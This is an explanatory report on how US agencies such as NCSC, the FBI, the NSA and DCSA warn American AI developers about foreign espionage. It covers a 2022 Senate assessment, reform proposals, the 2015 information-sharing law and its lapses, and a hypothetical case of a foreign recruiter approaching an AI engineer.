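# How US intelligence agencies protect American AI developers from foreign espionage

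## Who is supposed to protect AI companies from foreign spies

Counterintelligence is work to detect, prevent or exploit spying, sabotage and covert influence by foreign governments. American agencies built it up after the Second World War to protect their own operations, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Organizational Assessment* (2022), a study of the office that now leads US counterintelligence. Private companies now hold much of what foreign intelligence services look for. They include AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train advanced AI models.

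No single American agency is responsible for protecting AI companies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) coordinates the government's counterintelligence work and warns the private sector. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies (the "intelligence community"). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, have most of the direct contact with companies. Two agencies outside the intelligence community also have a role. One handles civilian cyber defense, and the other oversees security at companies that do secret work for the government.

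### What a foreign service would want

An AI developer's most valuable possession is probably the files that hold its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid for the training, and can weaken any restraints the developer built in by training the copy further.

A government that wants its own industry to catch up may care more about training methods, including the code, the choice and preparation of data, and records of failed experiments. Much of this knowledge is in researchers' heads, and a company may never notice that it has leaked. Chip designs matter most to a country that cannot freely buy the best American chips. Plans for new models, data centers or government contracts show a rival where the company is heading. An employee who cooperates with a foreign intelligence service can supply all of these for years,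 which makes access to staff valuable in itself.

During the Cold War, a foreign intelligence service generally had to send officers to the United States, recruit an insider or bug an office. Those methods persist, but hackers can now do some of the same work from abroad. An AI developer also has to consider investors who ask for technical detail, university partners, and suppliers whose equipment or software has access to its network. The Senate Intelligence Committee judged China a greater long-term threat than Russia because China is approaching parity with the United States in economic output and some aspects of military power, and competes with it economically and technologically as well as militarily. The Chinese government's Made in China 2025 plan named AI among the industries it wanted to dominate, and its 14th Five-Year Plan called for obtaining foreign technology through research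 partnerships, laboratories abroad and talent programs. Chinese law also requires citizens and companies to help the security authorities, so a Chinese supplier or visiting researcher can end up aiding espionage without having planned to.

Some of the activity that worries officials most is legal. The committee's example was the export of unclassified technology from American research institutions to China when no export controls apply. The FBI cannot arrest anyone for that, so a warning may be all the government can offer.

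### Who does what

Executive Order 12333, which divides up American intelligence work, gives the job of conducting counterintelligence to the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Department and its Defense Intelligence Agency, and the intelligence branches of the armed services. Inside the United States the FBI matters most, because its agents can investigate and arrest. They also give defensive briefings, which are private warnings to people or companies that a foreign intelligence service is targeting. In October 2019 the FBI set up a National Counterintelligence Task Force, which it chairs jointly with the CIA and the Defense Department. More than 50 government bodies had joined by 2022. Local task forces in the FBI's field offices include outsiders such as police chiefs and university leaders.

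The NSA contributes technical intelligence. Its analysts may learn from intercepted traffic that hackers are preparing to enter a company's network or are already inside it. The agency has an AI security unit, which CyberScoop reported the House Intelligence Committee's 2026 bill would write into law. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials expected an overhaul of the agency around five mission centers to begin in October.

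The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for civilian cyber defense. It leads the protection of federal networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications. CISA is poorly prepared for this work. When President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir to run it in November 2026, the agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director and was rebuilding after staff cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

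The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees companies cleared for secret government work. When the Senate committee wrote, it covered about 12,500 sites, roughly 100 of them universities. DCSA staff vet people, watch for foreign interest in cleared firms and help those firms reduce their exposure. They told the committee that their field offices can spot odd behavior sooner than the FBI can. But DCSA oversees only cleared work. An AI developer with a classified contract has a DCSA contact for the part of the business that handles it, but the model the company sells to the public may be entirely outside the agency's oversight.

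In practice, these agencies' responsibilities overlap. Suppose a foreign government's hackers enter an AI developer's network using a password from a contractor that government had paid. The FBI would have an espionage case, the NSA might have intercepted related communications, CISA would want to know whether other networks were at risk, and NCSC would be the natural office to warn the rest of the industry.

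In practice NCSC, the government's lead office for counterintelligence, may not be included when the government responds to foreign espionage. In 2020 the government discovered that Russian hackers had entered several federal networks through software from the company SolarWinds. The White House formed a group to coordinate the response but left out NCSC. President Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021 gave CISA the lead, with the FBI and NSA in support, and did not mention NCSC.

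### The center's legal duty and its powers

Congress created the forerunner of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) in the Counterintelligence Enhancement Act of 2002, as an independent office within the intelligence community. It moved the forerunner into the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) after creating ODNI in 2004. In December 2014 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, formed NCSC by merging the forerunner with several security offices, including a task force on insider threats (the risk that someone with authorized access steals, leaks or sabotages). Congress wrote NCSC into law in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2017, and the president now appoints its director, subject to Senate confirmation.

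By law, the director heads national counterintelligence for the whole government. Two of the center's duties under the 2002 act directly affect AI companies. The center must conduct outreach to the private sector and issue public warnings about intelligence threats. It must also survey how vulnerable the government and the private sector are to foreign intelligence, to find out what needs protection.

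Giving outreach to a coordinating office has a practical benefit. A CIA official told the Senate committee that the CIA is more limited in what it can tell companies, even when it has evidence of a specific threat, because the information could give one firm an advantage over its competitors. NCSC can remove the classified details and warn a whole sector. The CIA later added that it has effective programs for talking to industry within the law.

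The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) has broad duties but little power to carry them out. It has no agents to investigate thefts or make arrests. It can advise companies and describe the threat to them, but they are free to ignore it, and it cannot pay for better defenses. No law requires private firms to run a counterintelligence program. The center also cannot direct other agencies' spending. "While we can advocate, we cannot allocate funds," William Evanina, its director until early 2021, wrote to the committee. NCSC officials said that much of their influence depends on personal relationships.

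### What the Senate committee found in 2022

The committee's staff spent two years on their study and met dozens of current and former officials. They concluded that NCSC lacked a clear mission, sufficient authority and adequate resources.

The trouble with the mission starts with a disagreement over who takes part in counterintelligence. Evanina thought private companies must build their own counterintelligence capabilities because foreign services target them too. Michael Orlando, who succeeded him as acting director, held that only the intelligence agencies belong to the counterintelligence enterprise and that companies are its customers. Businesses were also split. Officials at a financial company wanted the government to bring business into the system, while those at an energy company said they ran an international firm for profit and were not part of the national security apparatus.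 One industry official said companies should not have to build their own "missile defense".

For an AI developer, this dispute is about who should look for the spies. The committee has long separated counterintelligence, which deals directly with what a foreign service is doing, from security, which reduces weaknesses. On Orlando's view, the developer secures its weights and the government pursues the spies. On Evanina's view, the developer should also look for the spies. That would require more of the government, which would have to share at least some of what it knows about them. Evanina's view seems closer to how an AI company has to operate, since the earliest signs of a theft will often appear in the company's own logs or be noticed by its managers.

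On NCSC's legal duties, the committee found that the center had not carried out the required vulnerability surveys for about ten years, although it had published a paper in 2021 on threats to emerging technologies. Its predecessor had begun outreach to companies only in 2010, and the center still had no outreach plan. Most of the company and university officials who met with committee staff described government outreach as very limited, and what they knew of it came from the FBI. Many people inside and outside the field had never heard of NCSC or could not recall its materials, according to the committee, which cited interviews with the FBI's own field offices in New York and Houston.

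The evidence about companies is narrower than the evidence about the agencies. The staff spoke to two private firms (in investment and energy), three universities and one research institution, and published their report two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The findings therefore don't show what leading AI developers were hearing from the government in those years, though nothing in them suggests that NCSC was giving those developers special attention.

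The center was also short of staff. Hiring someone from outside the government could take 12 to 18 months, and each hire needed ODNI's approval. Evanina had told senators in December 2020 that his staff was "significantly reduced". At the time of the report, the center had gone more than a year without a permanent director.

The committee made 17 recommendations. It said NCSC should write an outreach plan, seek the money and authority to resume the vulnerability surveys, and settle which intelligence agency protects which kind of private target. It also said Congress should decide whether to leave NCSC in ODNI or make it an independent agency, as Evanina wanted.

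An NCSC spokesperson told CyberScoop that the center appreciated the recommendations and would stay engaged with the committee. In the formal reply, which ODNI sent and the committee printed as an appendix, NCSC agreed that the government had to clarify who was responsible for what, but opposed creating an independent agency. Several of the center's officials had told the committee that independence might be the better course. Michelle Van Cleave, the first person to lead the national office, told senators in her *Statement for the Record* (2022) that the office had failed to accomplish its principal goals.

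### Plans to abolish or replace it

In 2025 the two intelligence committees in Congress proposed opposite changes to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC). Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate committee, introduced a bill in June to close NCSC and transfer its responsibilities to the FBI. His office said the bill would also cap full-time staff at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence at 650, and complained of an organization "where coordinators coordinate with other coordinators". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) then included the transfer to the FBI.

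Rick Crawford, also an Arkansas Republican and chairman of the House intelligence committee, proposed replacing NCSC with a stronger body. His plan became part of the House's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which would establish a National Counterintelligence Center. According to a supportive opinion column in the Washington Examiner, *Follow Rick Crawford’s plan to fix counterintelligence*, the center would stay under the Director of National Intelligence but have the personnel and authority that NCSC lacks.

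Cotton's plan would appeal to companies because they would deal with one agency, the FBI, which already has agents, field offices and contacts. The best argument against it came from FBI officials, who told the Senate committee in 2021 that some problems, including the supply chain, belong to no single agency and need a coordinator. A hacked chip supplier may concern the Commerce Department, the NSA and a foreign ally before the FBI has a suspect to investigate. Crawford's plan addresses that problem, but it depends on a strong ODNI, and ODNI has been shrinking.

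Congress included its final intelligence act for the year in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). In September 2026, NCSC was still part of ODNI and had kept its old name. The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 is written as though NCSC will continue to exist. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that the bill would improve information sharing between NCSC and state, local, tribal and territorial partners, a list that does not include private companies.

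### The center in late 2026

George "Wes" Street directs NCSC, with James Cangialosi as deputy and Shawn Thornton as executive director, according to the NCSC website in September 2026. In January 2026, the opening statement of NCSC's mission included outreach to at-risk private companies and public warnings. By September, the statement was about leading "proactive" activities across the government to detect, investigate and defeat foreign threats, and outreach had moved to a longer description below it. NCSC's legal duty is the same, and website wording is limited evidence, but the emphasis has shifted away from companies and toward operations that other agencies have to carry out.

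NCSC's size is not public. The Senate committee blacked out the staff numbers in its report, and only figures for ODNI as a whole indicate the trend. ODNI had about 1,600 employees in mid-2025, down from a peak of nearly 2,000, MeriTalk reported. Tulsi Gabbard stepped down as director in June 2026, and Bill Pulte, whom Trump installed as acting director, continued cutting staff. In late July he announced a 30% reduction and a fifth round of dismissals without disclosing how many people that round affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). It is not known how much of this fell on NCSC.

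Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took over ODNI in August. He has fired or reassigned several officials and wants to return the agency to its traditional work of coordination, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times. In October he also took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November he was due to serve as national cyber director as well, until the Senate confirms a permanent one (Matishak, 2026, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*). NCSC has lost colleagues, but its superior now has unusual influence over AI, which could help it reach AI developers if Clayton has time for counterintelligence alongside his other jobs.

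### Five questions for each case

Individual cases can show, at least partly, whether AI companies get useful warnings, which organization charts cannot. The public record is skewed toward failures, because a theft often ends in an indictment, while a warning that prevents one may stay secret permanently. Asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

1. Who knew first? It may have been an intelligence agency, the company, or an outsider such as a journalist. If the company caught the thief unaided, the agencies' knowledge played no part in the discovery.
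2. Whom did they tell? An agency can brief one security chief, a group of companies or the general public. Companies also hold information that the government needs, so the answer may run the other way.
3. How soon? What counts is the time between learning of the threat and passing it on, set against how quickly the spy could act. Someone can copy model weights in far less time than an agency may need to clear a secret report for release.
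4. How specific was the warning? A name, an account or a server address lets a company act the same day. A statement that China wants American AI does not.
5. What changed? A company might cut off a user, dismiss an employee or move its weights to safer machines, and the government might make an arrest or write a new rule. If nobody did anything differently, the warning had no visible effect, however early or exact it was.

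## How a secret warning reaches a company

How soon a company hears of a threat, and in how much detail, depends largely on what happens inside the government before anyone contacts the company. The following hypothetical case illustrates the process.

An engineer helps train an American AI developer's largest models. A man who claims to recruit experts for a consulting firm has written to her twice, offering to pay for her advice over dinner at a conference in Singapore. He works for a foreign intelligence service. The NSA intercepts a message in which his superior approves the payment. The conference begins in three weeks, so a useful warning has to arrive before then.

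### The report and its missing names

An NSA analyst first has to notice the message among many others. It may need translating, and it may identify the engineer only by a nickname or an online profile. If nobody works out that she trains AI models, no warning will reach her company.

If an analyst does work it out and writes a report, the report is secret mainly because of how the NSA learned of the dinner. Everyone in the field knows that spies pose as consultants, but very few people know that the NSA can read this officer's messages. If his service found out, it would change its communications, and the NSA would lose everything else it was learning from them. Officials keep the report secret to prevent that, which they call protecting "sources and methods".

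NSA analysts normally leave the identities of Americans out of their reports to protect privacy, and the rules treat a company incorporated in the United States as an American. The first version to reach the FBI may therefore mention only an employee of "a US company". To learn the names, an FBI official has to ask for them and give a reason. Such requests are routine, but someone first has to read the report and realize the names are worth requesting.

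### Permission to share

The FBI now knows whom to warn, but it cannot simply repeat an NSA secret to someone without a security clearance. The NSA, which collected the information, has to approve its release first. Usually the two agencies settle on a tearline, a version of the report with sources and methods removed. The name comes from reports laid out so that a reader could tear off the part that was safe to share.

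Officials may argue over every detail, because the details that would help a company most are often the ones that would expose the source. The full report has the foreign officer's name, the consulting firm he uses as cover, the sum and the date of the dinner. If only the officer and his superior know that the money came through, a warning that mentions it shows that someone was listening. The safest tearline, the version cleared for sharing, would be a general warning that foreign services use consulting offers to approach AI engineers at conferences, which the company's security chief has read many times. Naming the firm would be far more useful, because the chief could look for other employees who had heard from it.

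The FBI can sometimes get around this by finding the same fact elsewhere. If its agents come across the fake firm's website on their own, they can warn the company about the website without mentioning the NSA.

Private security companies don't need an intelligence agency's permission to publish their own findings. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes one such warning, from the security company Proofpoint. A China-aligned hacking group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee in an email to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. In other emails it posed as a former White House science official. Its links led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page that could capture passwords and active login sessions. Proofpoint published technical traces of the attacks that any company could search for in its own systems. The warning was specific but slow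 to become public. The fake Anthropic email dated from February 2026, and Proofpoint published on October 1.

### Warn the engineer or watch the spy

Even when it has a tearline, the FBI may decide to wait. Its agents might want to see whom else the officer meets in Singapore, or to gather evidence for a prosecution. They also can't be sure they can trust the engineer. If she has already agreed to help the officer, she could respond to a warning by destroying the evidence and alerting him so that he can go home.

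The company would see it differently, because it bears the risk while the FBI watches, and an arrest six months later would not undo the theft of its model weights.

No general rule requires US intelligence agencies to warn a company about espionage. A 2015 directive requires the agencies to warn people of impending threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but it does not cover the theft of trade secrets. The FBI therefore has to weigh, case by case, the risk to its investigation against the harm to the company. Short of a full warning, agents could ask the company's security chief to reduce the engineer's access under some ordinary pretext, or speak to the engineer alone and ask her to keep the appointment and report on it. Both options depend on trusting someone at the company, which is easier if the agents already know that person.

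### Who at the company can hear it

A security clearance allows a person to receive classified information up to a certain level. The holder must pass a background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the applicant. People who are not US citizens are generally ineligible, which rules out many AI researchers. A company that wants to store classified information on its premises needs its own clearance, and large foreign investors can complicate the government's review of the company.

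Congress has tried to make this easier for cyber threats. The 2015 information-sharing law requires the Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet departments to set up procedures for promptly sharing classified technical warnings with cleared people outside the government, according to its text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. The law also requires agencies to tell Congress how many clearances they grant for this purpose.

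A security chief with a clearance can hear the full story in a secure room at the FBI's local office, but she can't repeat it to the chief executive, the personnel department or the engineer's manager if they have no clearance. For any action she has to explain, she also needs the tearline.

In the invented case, she gets the tearline with ten days to spare, and it includes the consulting firm's name. She finds two more employees who received the same offer, tells them and the engineer what it was, and asks all three to pass on anything further. That is about as well as the system can work. With a vaguer tearline, she could only have reminded everyone going to Singapore to be careful. If the tip had been that the engineer was already cooperating, the company could have restricted the engineer's access, but firing her over one unsourced paragraph would have been legally risky and possibly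 unjust.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the cyber defense agency CISA, is Congress's main attempt to make companies and agencies exchange warnings more freely. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies may share information about cyber threats with each other and with the government. If they follow the law's procedures, nobody can sue them for sharing it, and the public cannot obtain it from the government through federal or state disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information from what they share.

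Participation is voluntary. Agencies cannot force a company to share information, and they cannot withhold warnings from a company because it has shared nothing, according to the law's text on GovInfo. The law also does not require a company that learns of a threat to warn others or to act, according to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary.

Much of the exchange can be automated. Through a program called Automated Indicator Sharing, a government server sends technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, and participating companies' security equipment can receive them in real time. Some of these signs come from classified operations, but they are unclassified when shared. If the false recruiter had sent the engineer a link to a fake login page, the program could have sent that address to other AI developers without anyone explaining how the government found it.

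The law was written to deal with hacking, and it offers little clear protection to a company that shares news of the dinner invitation. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include ways of tricking a user into "unwittingly" defeating a security control. That describes phishing, but an engineer who accepts money for her employer's secrets knows what she is doing. Much of the espionage that worries AI developers involves people rather than hacking.

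The act also does not specifically address AI, the Congressional Research Service noted. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires. But he wanted Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model without permission. A company may be unsure whether millions of ordinary-looking questions to its chatbot count as a cyber threat.

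Another weakness is that the lawsuit protection for companies that share information with the government does not expressly cover sharing with the FBI. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, a 2025 analysis by the law firm Wiley, explained that a company is protected only if it goes through the Department of Homeland Security's process. Yet the official an AI developer's security chief is most likely to know is the FBI agent in the local field office. A cautious lawyer would tell the security chief to file with Homeland Security first, which takes time.

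### What competitors may tell each other

AI developers compete for customers and staff, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Lawyers therefore worry about regular meetings between rival security teams, even though sharing threat information is very different from fixing prices. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to ease such worries by announcing that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

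Under the text on GovInfo, the 2015 law went further by letting companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other for a cybersecurity purpose, and by exempting that sharing from antitrust liability. The exemption covers only the sharing of threat information, not coordination on prices or products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Safe Harbor at Risk as September 2025 Deadline Nears*.

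Three AI developers could therefore safely exchange the addresses of servers that had attacked them. They would take more legal risk if they compared lists of suspicious job applicants and agreed not to hire anyone on them. The names are not obviously cyber threat indicators, and antitrust enforcers look for agreements among rivals about whom to hire. An applicant listed by mistake could also sue. It is safer for each company to describe the false identity or the trick and let the others make their own decisions.

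### Lapses and renewals

The law was due to last ten years, and Congress has since renewed it only for months at a time.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force |
| End of January to early February 2026 | Lapsed |
| Early February to December 11, 2026 | In force, after two extensions |

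The bill that reopened the government after the 2025 shutdown first revived the law, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. A spending act then extended it to the end of September 2026, and another temporary funding bill extended it to December 11, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

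The effect of the lapses is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) that uncertainty slowed sharing in 2025 but did not stop it. The security chief of the health industry's information-sharing center noticed that companies were less willing to share with the government, and that the FBI and Homeland Security seemed to send less back. A software trade group reported that its members were consulting lawyers more often before sharing. Daniel, who also wants the law renewed, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding their sharing. His account deserves some weight because it doesn't help his case for renewal. None of this evidence comes from AI developers.

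Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal of the information sharing law. He wants it to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials. Top cyber officials in the Trump administration want a simple extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. Only the House version of the bill has one.

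In early December 2026 the law was still in force but due to expire within days. Government funding expires on the same date, and senators expected another temporary bill lasting until February or March, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Earlier temporary bills also extended the law, so another short extension seems more likely than a long renewal or a long lapse. That would keep the protections in place, but no company can plan a permanent sharing program around them.

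### Contractors must report, AI developers mostly choose to

Information also has to go from companies to the government, and the rules for defense contractors differ from those for AI developers. A contractor cleared for classified work must report suspicious contacts to DCSA, the defense agency that oversees it. If the engineer in the invented case had worked on a classified weapons program, her employer would have had to report the recruiter's approach after learning of it, even if she had told him nothing.

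An engineer at an AI developer who receives the same kind of approach, such as a dinner invitation, may tell only the security team or simply delete the message. The company may call the FBI, but it has some reasons not to. The news might leak, investors might be alarmed, and agents might ask for more than the company wants to give. Contract rules can apply to the part of a developer that does classified work. A separate 2022 law requires certain critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments, but it doesn't cover dinner invitations.

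DCSA used mandatory reports to identify roughly 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology from cleared industry, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). That was up from more than 2,700 in the previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to more than 22,000.

These numbers cover cleared defense contractors and universities, so they don't measure spying on AI companies, but they give some idea of how much material an agency has to read. DCSA identified about 13 incidents for every 100 reports in the latest year, up from about 8 the year before. Better reports or a different way of counting could explain the increase. The number of reports fell, which could mean that contractors sent in fewer trivial ones or that they noticed less.

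The public evidence on AI developers is mostly anecdotal. One member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain access, had nearly doubled in a year, according to an IANS report on a New York Times investigation. The investigation also described a woman who approached a Google AI engineer at a New York gym. She claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He became suspicious and told Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. Because he reported the approach, Google could act without waiting for a tearline, the part of a classified report written for wider release.

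### The companies' own spy-catchers

AI developers have begun to hire people who used to do this work for the government. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, is on its board. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation that described "tented spaces" and turnstiles inside OpenAI's offices, where private and public meeting rooms have different access rules.

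Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching for trouble among its own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council that includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, a former senator. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

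Former officials are useful to a company because they know whom to call and can tell a routine warning from an urgent one. They may also understand what a vague tearline leaves out. They don't bring the government's current secrets with them, though, and their clearances don't automatically transfer to the new job. They probably help most by improving what the company can find out by itself and by getting FBI agents to answer its calls faster.

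Anthropic disclosed one result of such work in the filing for its November 2026 stock market listing. It wrote that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. The statement about false identities refers to things that had already happened, whereas companies tend to list every conceivable danger in these filings. It does not give the number of applicants or attribute them to any country. Rivals and the FBI would benefit from knowing what those applications looked like.

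Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave staff new security advice in 2026, according to the Times investigation. The advice across the three companies ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. The advice is crude, and a rule aimed at single men would be unfair to them and wouldn't cover anyone else. But companies can adopt such advice immediately because it requires no secret intelligence.

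### Proposals for better channels

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief before the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, collected several of the ideas for improving on this. It called on intelligence agencies to look specifically for foreign efforts against AI developers and to share what they find quickly, through both classified and unclassified channels. It based this proposal on an existing program that gives infrastructure companies classified threat briefings.

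With a standing classified channel, the FBI would not have to find the right person at a company each time. Each developer would need cleared staff before a crisis starts, so faster clearances would help. Even with both, the agency that collected a secret would still have to approve its release. In the invented case, a standing channel might have cut a few days from the three weeks by speeding up delivery. A tearline agreed in advance for common situations, such as fake consulting firms, might save more time.

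The article also proposed treating AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with one federal agency responsible for helping it. The Energy Department already does something similar for electricity companies through a program that shares cyber risk information. A lead agency would give a small developer an obvious place to ask for help, which it lacks now.

Another proposal was an information-sharing and analysis center for AI, a body through which companies exchange warnings with each other and the government. Banks, hospitals and other industries have had such centers for years, and a bipartisan Senate working group had endorsed one for AI. The White House took up the idea in its AI Action Plan and assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security. But the center the plan described would spread information about AI security across critical infrastructure, so it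 would serve the power companies and hospitals that use AI at least as much as the developers whose models foreign spies want to steal.

The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and national security addressed the developers' problem more directly by telling agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, including help with vetting staff. Congress has not updated the 2015 law for AI because it has been unable to agree on a long renewal of any kind. In 2025 a House committee unanimously approved a bill with selected changes, but the full House had not voted on it by October 2026.

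### Objections to sharing more

Privacy was the main worry when Congress debated the 2015 law. The record on technical warnings is reassuring, since recent inspector general reviews had found no personal information shared in violation of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is less reassuring for warnings about people, which often have to name someone to be useful. An engineer named to her employer may lose access or promotion because of evidence she never sees. People with relatives abroad are especially exposed, since a foreign service can threaten those relatives and an employer can hold the connection against them. Where agents have no reason to suspect the engineer herself, they could reduce the harm by warning her first and letting her decide what to tell the company.

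Favoritism is harder to avoid, because agencies can choose whom to warn. A company that receives a warning gains no right to further ones, and its competitors gain no right to the same one, according to the 2015 law's text on GovInfo. Agencies will find it easier to call OpenAI, which has a former NSA director on its board, than a thirty-person company without a full-time head of security. Yet the small company may hold a training method worth stealing. An industry center or a public advisory would reach it, but agencies put less detail into a warning as the audience grows, because every extra reader could leak it. Some unfairness is probably unavoidable if warnings are to be specific. An agency could limit it by telling every developer that faces the same threat, whatever its size.

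Companies also have reason to ask how safe their secrets are with the government. US officials believe China-linked hackers most likely carried out recent breaches of systems used by the CIA and the FBI, according to a December 4 New York Times report relayed in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). The hackers used Artex, a tool in which AI agents automate much of an attack. One likely target was the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which holds police records. The significance of the breaches was still unclear, and they do not show that AI developers lost anything through the government. But the 2015 law's exemption from public disclosure does not protect companies' secrets from hackers who break into government systems.

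Keeping everything in-house has its own risks, because the companies are not obviously safer. The Financial Times reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked defenses against China's hackers. A sensible developer would be selective about what it shares with the government. The address of a server that attacked it gives away little, even if the agency's files later leak. A plan of the company's network, showing where the model weights are and which protections are unfinished, would be valuable to the same hackers, and the FBI rarely needs one to deliver a warning.

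## The counterintelligence center's outreach to AI companies since 2021

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) relies heavily on public documents to reach industry, along with talks by its officials. Public documents avoid most of the delays in the Singapore case, because nobody has to clear secret information for release before companies can read them. AI has been one of the center's priorities since October 2021, but little of what it has published since then is specifically about AI companies.

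### Five sectors

On October 21, 2021, Michael Orlando, then the center's acting director, held a rare press briefing to issue new warnings about China's ambitions in technology. The center would focus its industry outreach on five sectors: AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, autonomous systems and the bioeconomy, including biotechnology. Orlando said the United States "can't afford to lose" ground to China in these areas, according to The Independent's *US intel warns China could dominate advanced technologies* (2021).

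The center gave its reasons in a fact sheet, *Protecting Critical and Emerging U.S. Technologies from Foreign Threats*. It chose sectors that it thought the country had to protect for its economy and national security. Its concerns differed by sector. According to Axios's (2021) summary of the fact sheet, American chip companies depend on a single firm in Taiwan for key components, and autonomous systems give hackers more to attack. Officials counted AI among the technologies that could eventually give China a decisive military edge.

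NCSC promised only information and advice. It would renew its efforts to warn executives, academics and state and local officials about the risks of accepting Chinese money or expertise. It would encourage companies to control their intellectual property and improve security, but would not tell them to turn Chinese investors away. Orlando said he was not advocating a "decoupling" of the two economies. He also declined to say whether the government should restrict Chinese investment, because suggesting policy was not his role. Companies therefore had to decide for themselves how much business to give up to reduce the risks.

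Orlando admitted that years of similar warnings had not worked. People were "not digesting this", he told reporters, according to The Independent. He responded mostly by repeating the warning to fewer industries.

### What the center published

Much of the center's later outreach belongs to a series of bulletins called *Safeguarding Our Future*. Each bulletin describes one foreign intelligence threat and some ways to reduce it. NCSC lists 14 from March 2023 to April 2026. The table shows the ones that matter most to AI companies, and *Secure Innovation*, a separate set of guides.

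| Date | Publication | Issued by | Intended readers | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2023 | *U.S. Business Risk* | NCSC | Companies operating in China | New laws give the Chinese government more access to company data |
| July 24, 2024 | *Safeguarding Our Innovation* | NCSC, another ODNI office, Air Force and Navy units | Startups | Foreign investors may be after sensitive data |
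| October 2024 | *Secure Innovation* | NCSC and allied services | Young technology companies and their investors | Build in basic security early, and check partners and investors |
| April 8, 2025 | *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* | NCSC, FBI, DCSA | Current and former federal employees | An online recruiter may work for a foreign intelligence service |
| August 25, 2025 | *Safeguarding Academia* | NCSC and federal partners | Colleges and universities | Foreign services want research, researchers and computing resources |
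| September 4, 2025 | *Safeguarding Western Tech Startups* | NCSC, another ODNI office, Air Force investigators, Canada's security service | Startups | Check who runs a pitch competition, and reveal only what is necessary |
| April 15, 2026 | *Safeguarding Our Data, Intellectual Property, and Technology from Non-traditional Collectors* | NCSC | Government agencies, companies and research institutions | People with no direct tie to a spy service may still collect for a foreign government |

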